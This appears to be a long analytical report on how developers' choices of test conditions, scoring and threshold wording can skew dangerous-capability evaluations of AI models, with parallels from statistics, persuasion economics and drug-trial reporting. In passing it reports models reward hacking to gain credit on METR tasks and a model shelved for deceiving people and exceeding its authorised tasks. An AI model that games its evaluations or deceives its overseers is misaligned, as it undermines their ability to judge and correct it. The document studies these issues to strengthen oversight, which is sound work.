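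How many attempts a test should allow depends on the danger. A small chance of success per attempt is enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times unnoticed and recognise a success, but an attacker who is locked out after one failure has only the single-attempt rate. Both limits are defensible, so a developer can choose the lower one without deceiving anyone. The choice matters most when the model rarely succeeds. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, a ten-attempt test will find nothing 99% of the time, but a thousand-attempt test will find at least one success about 63% of the time.

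The 65% figure is also a maximum for a model that solves 10% of tasks on average. If that model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, the score stays at 10% however many attempts it gets. If it has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others, ten attempts give about 45%. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the result of a long test from the average of a short one. They must either know how success varies from task to task or run the longer test.

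Limits on tokens and time work in a similar way, but can be harsher. If a model needs 3 million tokens to finish a break-in, it will fail every attempt capped at 2.5 million, however many attempts it gets.

### One analysis that could have gone another way

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a team can still have the selection problem even if it does only one run and one analysis, because it might have analysed the data differently if the data had come out differently.

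Gelman and Loken give the example of a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to do differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher would do only one analysis in either case. But because either finding would fit the theory, as would many others, the usual calculation of how often chance alone would produce such a result is wrong. Gelman and Loken note that researchers who face this criticism tend to reply that they picked only one analysis for the data they saw. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because different data could have led them to a different analysis.

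In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the choice that changes the result often comes when someone reads the transcripts. Suppose every run of 100 tasks contains four successes caused by a flaw in the test and four failures caused by a crashed tool. If the team corrects both, the errors cancel, and a model with a true success rate of 55% has a 16% chance of scoring below 50%. Suppose instead that the team accepts a score below 50% as reassuring, but checks a higher one for successes that shouldn't count. It then removes the four false successes and never looks for the four false failures. Any original score below 54% now ends up below 50%, and the chance of that is about 42%, even though every correction was right and the team did only one run and one review.

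*People are missing the point on Wansink* (Gelman, 2018) warns against treating such errors mainly as misconduct. Doing so may lead critics to accuse honest researchers of cheating, and researchers who know they haven't cheated may conclude that their work is sound. The warning also applies to AI companies.

A few small freedoms in how researchers run a study can add up to a large error. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. They counted how often a researcher would still find a "statistically significant" effect, meaning one that chance alone should produce at most 5% of the time. They ran 15,000 simulations for each kind of freedom.

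| What the researcher may decide after seeing the data | How often a false effect appears |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people to each group of 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three groups | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

In another simulation, the researcher started with 10 people in each group, tested for significance after every addition, and stopped on reaching it or at 50 people per group. A false effect appeared 22% of the time. To show that this could happen with real people, Simmons and colleagues used such freedoms to "find" that students became almost a year and a half younger after listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four". They wrote that such behaviour is "not the by-product of malicious intent" and blamed unclear rules combined with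 the desire for a particular result.

These percentages don't carry over directly to danger tests, because a psychologist usually hopes to find an effect and a developer usually hopes to find none. Finding none is easier in one respect, since a small study will often miss a real effect without any selection. Suppose people complete 30% of a set of dangerous laboratory tasks without a model's help and 50% with it. A study that gives one task to each of 20 people per group will find no significant difference about three times in four. With 200 people per group, that will happen less than 2% of the time. A developer that reports "no significant uplift" from the small study is telling the truth, but the result provides very little evidence about whether the model helps.

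### A test designed to persuade

A regulator might demand to see the full protocol and every result. That would stop the developer from hiding runs, but the developer would keep its advantage if it still designed the test.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) makes the argument with a prosecutor who chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report everything the investigation finds. In the example, the judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor wants convictions. The prosecutor can still get the judge to convict 60% of defendants.

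The same numbers can be applied to AI models. Suppose 30 of every 100 models are safe and 70 are dangerous, and nobody can tell which are which before testing. A regulator approves a model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no test, each model is only 30% likely to be safe, so the regulator rejects them all. With a perfect test, it approves the 30 safe ones.

The developer can do better with a test that every safe model and some dangerous models pass. Let q be the share of dangerous models that pass. Out of 100 models, 30 safe ones and 70q dangerous ones pass, so a model that passes is safe with probability 30/(30 + 70q). The regulator approves it if this probability is at least one half, which means that 70q can be at most 30. The largest share for which the regulator still approves models that pass is therefore q = 3/7. Thirty dangerous models then pass alongside the 30 safe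 ones, and the regulator approves all 60.

The regulator knows the test's design and correctly concludes that a model that passes is 50% likely to be safe, which just meets its standard, and that a model that fails is certainly dangerous. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these probabilities average 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, which was the regulator's estimate before the test. Honest evidence can't change the average belief of someone who interprets it correctly. But the developer can choose how far each result moves the regulator's belief, and it designs the test so that as many models as possible just meet the standard.

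The test benefits the developer but not the regulator. Without it, the regulator would reject every model and make 70 correct decisions. With it, the regulator correctly rejects 40 models and correctly approves 30, which is still 70 correct decisions.

A limit on attempts could produce such a test. Suppose a safe model never completes a certain attack, a dangerous one completes it in a little over 8% of attempts, and a model fails the test if it succeeds even once. With ten attempts, three in seven dangerous models would pass. With nine, too many would pass and the regulator would stop trusting the test. With twenty, the regulator would approve only 43% of models, and 70% of those would be safe. The developer does best by choosing ten, because that is the weakest test the regulator will still accept.

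The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The developer and the regulator start with the same belief, so the developer has no private knowledge of whether its model is safe.
- The developer wants approval equally whether the model is safe or dangerous.
- The developer can adjust the test finely enough to let exactly the right share of dangerous models pass.
- The regulator sees the design and the true result, and interprets them correctly.
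- The regulator approves when the evidence only just meets its standard.
- The regulator can't demand a different test or gather evidence of its own.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer reports its result truthfully, but they show that the outcome stays the same if the developer may withhold results, provided the regulator knows which test it ran and can check whatever it discloses. They also show that the developer could not gain more under other rules of communication, so 60% is a ceiling if the other assumptions hold. They say drug trials fit the model well because companies must submit the design in advance. Pre-registration prevents a company from choosing among results, but the company can still pre-register a weak test.

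The last assumption is the easiest for a regulator to break. A regulator who is exactly undecided would benefit from a little more evidence, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out about the judge in their example. If the regulator can run ten more attempts itself, the developer can no longer rely on a test that only just meets the standard.

A stricter standard also helps. If a proportion m of models is safe and the regulator approves a model only when it is at least t likely to be safe, the developer can win approval for at most m/t of its models. When 30% of models are safe, raising t from 50% to 90% lowers that maximum from 60% to 33%, and only one in ten approved models is then dangerous. A 50% standard makes sense only if approving a dangerous model is no worse than blocking a safe one. If it is nine times worse, the regulator should require 90%, and even that seems low for capabilities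 that could cause severe harm.

Real regulators may not interpret the evidence as well as the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment in which people played researchers, who could select their samples strategically, and evaluators, who decided whether to approve. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators did not, and the difference was significant. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

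### When the applicant pays for the research

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) adds the cost of testing to the persuasion model and finds that letting the applicant control the research is sometimes better for society, even when the applicant is biased. Without that cost, the model makes applicant-run testing look bad for the public.

In the model, an applicant pays for research as it goes along, and everyone sees the results. The shared belief that the product is good rises and falls with the evidence. The applicant applies for approval when the belief reaches an upper level S, and gives up when it falls to a lower level s, where further research no longer seems worth the money. Because honest evidence can't move the belief up or down on average, a belief that starts at b reaches S before s with probability (b − s)/(S − s).

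With the same 100 models and b = 0.3, a developer whose research is free and who needs only a belief of 0.5 never gives up early, so s = 0 and the formula gives the 60% from the persuasion model. If research is costly and the developer gives up when the belief falls to 0.1, it wins approval for 50 models, 25 of them dangerous, and abandons 5 safe ones. If the regulator demands 0.9, the developer needs more research to win approval and might give up sooner, say at 0.2. The regulator then approves only about 14 models, one or two of them dangerous, but the developer abandons about 17 of the 30 safe ones. A stricter standard keeps out dangerous models, but it also discourages the research that would have shown others to be safe.

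Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. In the first, the applicant makes one take-it-or-leave-it request, so it stops researching as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval. This arrangement lets through the most bad products and loses the fewest good ones. In the second, the regulator can keep asking for more evidence. It asks too often because the applicant pays for the research, and the applicant responds by giving up early. In the third, the regulator commits to a standard before the research begins. It sets a lower standard than it otherwise would, to encourage the applicant to continue. Both sides do better than under open-ended demands. Developers who complain about evaluators' changing requests therefore have a fair point, and a standard fixed in advance would help them too.

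If research and delay cost nothing, a regulator that commits in advance makes no errors and is clearly better than an applicant in control. Once these costs are high enough, the applicant in control is better. The regulator ignores the applicant's costs and the applicant's benefit from approval, so it sets a standard that is too strict for society as a whole, and too many good products go unapproved.

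This is a serious argument for developer involvement, but it applies to some AI tests more than others. AISI found that single runs of automated cyber tests are cheap, so saving money on them is little reason to accept a higher risk of approving a dangerous model. The argument is stronger for trials with human volunteers and weeks of expert testing, because these cost far more and the delay can keep a useful model from the public.

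The result also requires more openness than AI developers usually offer. Henry and Ottaviani assume that the applicant has no private information at the start. They let it see results privately only if it can prove what it found and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. A developer that has already tested its model in-house and doesn't say how often fails both conditions. Their measure of welfare counts only the applicant and the evaluator, so it works for a danger test only if the evaluator gives full weight to harm to other people.

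Economists built these models for other industries. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that much similar work could be done on AI evaluations, which may differ from other evaluations in ways that deserve their own study.

### When a developer's choice does no harm

Many of a developer's choices don't change the conclusion because the model's score is far from the threshold. If a model's true rate is 80% and the threshold is 50%, the threshold is more than seven standard errors away in a test of 100 tasks, and choosing the lowest of ten runs won't bring the score near it. Gelman and Loken likewise accept that, in science generally, forking paths matter little where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

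A choice is also harmless if it doesn't affect the score, as with a token limit set above the point where success stops rising. Evidence of where that point lies should preferably come from the model under test, since a newer model may make better use of a high limit.

Asking for more attempts, better tools or a later checkpoint can only make the verdict more cautious. Weak test conditions do no harm if the model crosses the threshold anyway.

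Setting the test conditions before anyone has seen results prevents the developer from picking a lucky run, but the developer may still choose a weak design. Full reporting helps with both problems. If a developer publishes the success rate for each number of attempts from one to twenty, the choice of headline number hardly matters, because readers can use the limit that fits the danger they care about. They still won't know the success rate for more than twenty attempts.

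In the persuasion example, the developer gains from every approval, including those of dangerous models. If releasing a dangerous model would instead cost it more in damages and lost business than it would earn, it would want the perfect test that approves only the 30 safe ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly find that a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician may have a strong general bias and still prefer a fully revealing study, as long as the policy the lobbyist wants depends enough on the truth. A developer's eagerness to release is therefore less of a problem if it would no longer want to release a model it learned was dangerous. Outsiders can't easily check this, especially when a rival is about to launch.

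## Which test conditions have AI developers chosen or changed, and what difference did it make?

In several documented cases, changing the test conditions greatly changed the result. Most involve product benchmarks, where companies want high scores and outsiders can compare the published results. The clearest case involving a danger threshold is Anthropic's August 2026 statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research.

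### Two harnesses for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and learn how each game works. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on members of the public and found that people can solve all of them.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's official harness, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the test through its own interface with two extra features, one that kept the reasoning from step to step and one, called compaction, that summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI claimed that its model then beat Anthropic's Opus 5, and argued that a benchmark always measures the software around a model as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings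 to keep comparisons fair.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness adds the two features OpenAI had asked for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

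| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra solved nearly everything even at the lowest settings. Its scores under the standard harness missed most of that ability at low effort and more than a third of it at the highest. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens.

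GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If ARC-AGI-3 were a test for dangerous capabilities with a threshold of 80%, the model would cross it only with the adapted setup. The gap of about 30 points is six times the standard error of a 100-task test, so chance explains little of it.

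ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. In tests for dangerous capabilities, performance with those features usually matters more, because an attacker would use them too.

OpenAI's choice of harness was an ordinary technical judgement, and ARC Prize published both sets of scores, so everyone could see its effect. But the opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, was selective, giving the 99.9% score without mentioning the harness or the lower score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for basing such a large claim on that figure. Readers who compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would credit the new model with a gain that came partly from the software around it. On ARC Prize's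 own harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain.

### Larger budgets and disqualified successes

The token budgets evaluators choose can have a similar effect on real tests for dangerous capabilities. When AISI raised the token limit for its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI cited this result in its May 2026 advice to evaluators and concluded that such a score should count as performance at that budget, not as the limit of what a model can do. It also reported that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness used compaction.

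OpenAI made the same argument about ARC-AGI-3, where it wanted a higher score and a better harness produced one. The company has been consistent, because it also gives this advice about tests for dangerous capabilities, where the advice works against its interest.

Scoring rules can matter as much as budgets. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Its staff then read the transcripts and found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

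METR made and reported this correction itself, so it was a technical judgement, and probably a good one. But it halved the result, which is why reviewers also need to look for failures caused by broken tasks, another hazard on OpenAI's list. The correct treatment is less obvious in a cyber test, because a model that finds an unintended way past the scoring software may be showing the skill the evaluators are looking for.

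### Private variants and the Llama 4 entry

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. Meta had 27 private versions, all of which appeared within a single month, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models.

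Besides giving a company more chances at a lucky high score, private testing let it collect prompts and votes from real users, which it could use to train models for later attempts. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the work after noticing that the Arena showed one of their models to users less often than rival models. Their interest is a reason to check the analysis, but the private versions existed regardless of who counted them.

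In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place score for Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena leaderboard. The version that earned the score was an experimental one, tuned for conversation, that the public could not download. When the Arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Meta had disclosed the difference by calling the high-scoring version "experimental" in its announcement, but many readers missed this. The company said that it routinely tries out custom variants.

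Both cases involved selection, which the Arena's rules allowed. After the Llama 4 episode, the organisers said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed the policy to prevent similar confusion. They were less willing to limit private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended permanently publishing every submitted result and setting a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time. The organisers disputed parts of the analysis and declined to publish scores for unreleased models, saying that the community could not test those models for itself. That objection has some merit, but the organisers could publish the number of private versions without publishing their scores.

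Meta gave the Arena a version of Llama 4 that performed better there than the one it released. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer could do the opposite and give evaluators a less dangerous version than the one it plans to sell. This would be harder for evaluators to discover than it was for the Arena, which could download the released Llama 4 model and run it.

### Had AI doubled Anthropic's research speed?

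Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. A model reaches the threshold if two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
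- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

METR also read the private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to progress 1.97 times as fast as before. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as about two than as below two.

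Anthropic's public statement was true of its central estimate, but nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The choice of which models to include makes a larger difference. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Readers of the public report would have learned that the company was below its threshold and less sure of this than before, but not that it considered a crossing plausible.

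That is a mild case of selective reporting. Anthropic publicly admitted that its confidence had fallen, and it gave the fuller version to METR, an evaluator that was free to disagree. METR disagreed, concluding that models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

These two conclusions are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. They also mean the wording of the August report probably did little harm. The same approach could do more harm if the company uses it at a threshold closer to catastrophe.

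The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. In the same month, OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its Critical cyber threshold, while Anthropic considered it plausible that its models had passed a threshold but reported that they had not. Anthropic would have treated the threshold as crossed under OpenAI's rule, and OpenAI might have continued work on Astra as before under Anthropic's. When a policy sets a numerical threshold without specifying the required degree of certainty, the developer chooses that degree after seeing the evidence.

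By early November, Anthropic had written in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it, but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen METR's unredacted report.

Cotra may well be right, but METR did not measure quite what the policy describes, so its finding of a doubling doesn't settle the question. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Brinsa reports that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger. If the company's fastest sustained pace had been 20% above the average, progress at twice the average would be only about 1.7 times the policy's baseline (2/1.2). METR's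 finding also concerned well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities.

The second condition is also open to interpretation. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but it attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The condition is met if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI has to account for all of it, because 80% of the extra speed gives a factor of only 1.8. Anthropic redacted the part of METR's assessment that contains much of the evidence that might resolve these questions.

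### Rewriting the thresholds

Anthropic had changed this threshold shortly before judging itself against it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the policy changes since the previous report, all made within six months. Anthropic set new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It also changed the dates that each report covers, which determine the models it must report on, as well as what it may redact and how others review the report.

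Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions went from simple statements to more detailed ones. The detail is useful because it let Cotra compare the July wording with METR's findings and reach a different verdict from the company's. With a vaguer threshold, the two sides might have argued only about what the threshold meant.

Companies can also have honest reasons to revise a threshold. They wrote their first policies before anyone knew how models would develop, and a definition that seemed clear in 2023 may not fit a system that does much, but not all, of a researcher's work. Anthropic made its changes openly, dating and listing them. The changes would be more convincing if someone outside the company had approved them, or if Anthropic had also applied the old definition to the same models and published both results. METR did something similar when it changed its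 set of tasks for measuring time horizons. It announced the change and retested models under the new setup, so that readers could separate progress in the models from changes in the measurement.

OpenAI revised its own rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. The new version removed persuasion from the dangers that the company tracks with capability thresholds. It also allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI said so publicly. OpenAI announced these changes, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that its list left out another: the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose.

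This last change affects elicitation directly, because further training is one of the strongest ways to bring out a hidden ability. OpenAI had a reasonable case for dropping the duty, since few outsiders can retrain a model that runs only on its servers, and it did run such tests on gpt-oss, which anyone can modify. But it could have announced the removal. Leaving it off the list of changes made it look more like quiet selection than an amendment.

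### Less time to test

That same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months previously. Some testers of a model called o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made its tests more efficient.

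Automation saves time on existing tests but helps less when those tests have become too easy for a model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to quickly find an upper bound on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not establish the upper bound without first building more hard tasks.

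METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It also saw the model misread detailed instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. This evidence is useful, but it supports a safety claim less strongly than a test that the model clearly fails.

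The shortage of time and the shortage of hard tasks make each other worse, because an evaluator that first sees a new model a week or two before launch can't design a test around its particular strengths. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days, and its own tests only supplemented what it knew from Anthropic and from earlier models. Whether a short window reflects negotiation or selection depends on what the developer knew, which the evaluator can't tell from the window's length. A company might offer ten days because of its launch date, which is negotiation under pressure, or because its own tests took twenty days to find a problem, which is selection.

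### Do the companies' reports support their conclusions?

Critics argued in 2025 that developers' evaluation reports mostly did not support their safety claims. Their main complaint was that companies published high scores on tests of dangerous knowledge or skill and concluded that the model was safe, without explaining why those scores were reassuring or what result would have changed that conclusion. The critics also said that companies did too little to bring out their models' best performance, and gave too little detail for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

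In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4 without them. Treating the models differently is reasonable if they differ enough, but critics could not work out from the published results what threshold the company had used.

Defenders replied that high scores on these tests overstated a model's practical ability. A typical test task is self-contained, and the model can read everything it needs at once. An engineer who spends an hour fixing a fault in a large program relies on knowledge of that program built up over months, which a one-hour test doesn't require. On this view, a company is right to demand very high scores before it declares a model dangerous, and weak elicitation matters less.

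The reply was plausible in 2025, when models did poorly on long tasks. It is weaker now that they work for hours with memory and tools. It also didn't address the complaint about the lack of explanation, and even people who defended Anthropic's high standards wished the company had shown its reasoning. If a developer believes a score of 80% on a virology test is harmless because laboratory work needs other skills, it can say so before the test and name the score that would worry it.

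The critics' best-documented example is METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, based partly on a small survey about how people used its model. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of ten people, that would shift the result by ten percentage points in the reassuring direction. METR also objected that the answer options were too coarse, that people are poor at judging such questions, and that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

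METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response.

The miscounted answer looks like a mistake. It favoured Anthropic, but one error can't show whether the company checks convenient results less carefully than inconvenient ones. The episode does show that a developer can reach a correct conclusion on inadequate evidence, and that readers who judged the report by its conclusion would have missed the problem.

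### When a developer's own tests stopped a release

OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model fell short of the company's standards for alignment with human intentions, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more often and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

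This is strong evidence that developers do not always arrange to pass. OpenAI controlled the tests, the standard and the decision, yet it gave up a flagship release at a time of intense competition. Including its restrictions on Astra in August, OpenAI made two decisions to its own disadvantage in two months, both as a result of its own evaluations.

The case is a limited guide to dangerous-capability evaluations because it involved alignment tests. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so commercial and safety reasons supported the same decision. A model that is merely very good at hacking creates a sharper conflict between the two, because customers may want that skill.

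OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If it had improved the training and the new model passed by a wide margin, the delay worked as it should. But a developer that simply keeps producing versions until one passes has the same problem as a team that reports the lowest of several runs. If an unacceptable model has a 16% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of two such models passes is 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. The number of failed versions therefore affects how much a pass shows. In this case the public knows of at least one failed version, because the decision became news.

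### Choices that left no public record

These cases don't support an estimate of how often developers skew test conditions, because they came to light when someone other than the developer had independent access or when the developer chose to speak. ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself, the researchers who found Meta's private versions had the leaderboard's data, and METR had read Anthropic's private report. When a developer tests its own model and publishes a single score, outsiders usually have nothing to compare it with.

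This also distorts comparisons between companies. Anthropic appears often in this record partly because it let METR see the material that contradicted its public wording. A company that showed nobody its private estimates would look better. If readers punished Anthropic for the discrepancy, its competitors would have a reason to share less.

The known cases also mostly involve product benchmarks and inflated scores. None shows a developer deliberately choosing a weak harness or an early checkpoint to keep a model under a danger threshold. This is mildly reassuring about companies that have let evaluators see their internal records, but it is very weak evidence about the others, because a developer that tried three harnesses and reported only the lowest score would publish the same report as one that had tried only the weakest harness.

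## What happened when drug companies designed and reported their own trials?

Outsiders rarely learn what an AI developer planned to measure before it knew the results. Drug trials are better documented. A company must submit a written plan to an ethics committee and, in the United States, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Researchers have obtained many of these plans and compared them with the published results.

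The plan, or protocol, sets out which patients can take part, what dose they receive, what the comparison group receives instead, how long treatment lasts, and what the primary outcome is. The analysis plan, which may be a separate document, specifies the calculations, such as which statistical test to use and how to count patients who drop out. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. If a plan was written before the researchers "broke the blind" and learned who was taking the drug, nobody can have fitted it to the results.

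The company that pays for a trial is its sponsor. A sponsor can depart from the protocol when it reports the results, or it can write a protocol that favours its drug and then follow it.

### Study 329, outcome by outcome

In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents with major depression. For eight weeks, 275 patients took paroxetine, a placebo or an older antidepressant called imipramine. *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller, Ryan and colleagues, 2001) concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". In a Brown University press release, *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001), Keller called the trial "the first substantial evidence of a safe and effective treatment" with an antidepressant at that age.

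The protocol named two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, on which clinicians score depression from 0 to 52. One was the average fall in the score, and the other was the share of "responders", patients whose score at least halved or ended at 8 or lower.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from GSK's records, following the original protocol. The table compares that protocol with the eight depression measures that Keller and colleagues reported. Lower average scores are better. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, and Keller and colleagues treated values of 0.05 or below as significant.

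| Measure after eight weeks | In the protocol? | Paroxetine | Placebo | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average fall in Hamilton score | Primary | 10.7 | 9.1 | 0.13 |
| Responders | Primary | 66.7% | 55.2% | 0.11 |
| Average score on nine interview items about depression | Secondary | 16.6 | 19.3 | 0.07 |
| Average rating of overall improvement | Secondary | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| Hamilton score of 8 or lower | No | 63.3% | 46.0% | 0.02 |
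| Hamilton item on depressed mood | No | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.001 |
| Interview item on depressed mood | No | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| Rated "much" or "very much" improved | No | 65.6% | 48.3% | 0.02 |

Paroxetine showed no statistically significant advantage over the placebo on four measures from the protocol, and the four measures on which it did were not in the protocol. Paroxetine also failed to beat the placebo on the protocol's measures of daily functioning, self-esteem and general health.

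The switch is easiest to see in the responder measure. In their methods section, Keller and colleagues gave the protocol's definition, which counted patients whose score either ended at 8 or lower or halved. In their results, they listed "response" as a primary outcome on which paroxetine had beaten the placebo, but the significant result counted only patients whose score ended at 8 or lower. Their own table shows a p-value of 0.11 when patients whose score halved are included.

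They list the failures in the table and acknowledge in the discussion that the total Hamilton score did not differ significantly. But the abstract, which is all that many doctors read, gives the four successes and omits both primary results.

GSK wrote in its internal report on the trial that it added the four extra measures in an analysis plan about two months before it broke the blind. If so, GSK chose the measures before seeing the results but did not disclose the amendment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan and never received it. The protocol required GSK to file any change as an amendment, and GSK had filed others.

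The same internal report compared paroxetine with the placebo on 28 measures. If the drug did nothing and the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result in its favour about half the time. Measures of depression overlap, which lowers that figure but also makes four significant results in the drug's favour weaker evidence than they look.

Paroxetine did slightly better than the placebo in every row of the table, so it may have had a small benefit. But the protocol defined a clinically meaningful difference as 4 points on the Hamilton scale, and the difference in the trial was 1.6. Le Noury and colleagues found no significant errors in the main effectiveness data. They reached the opposite conclusion from the same numbers because they used the outcomes named in advance.

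### Counting suicidal patients

The company wanted to find a benefit but no harm, so the safety half of Study 329 is a closer parallel to a dangerous-capability evaluation than the half that measured benefit. In the safety half, the number of harms counted changed with the method used.

| Who counted | Suicidal or self-injuring patients on paroxetine (of 93) | On placebo (of 87) |
| --- | --- | --- |
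| Keller and colleagues | 5 | 1 |
| The company's internal report | 7 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues | 11 | 2 |

The company's coding system mostly classified suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". Keller and colleagues then grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness as "nervous system" events, for a total of 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, the totals were 61 and 15. They also listed only side effects that occurred in at least 5% of a group. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, but the doctors running the trial attributed only one of these, a headache, to the drug.

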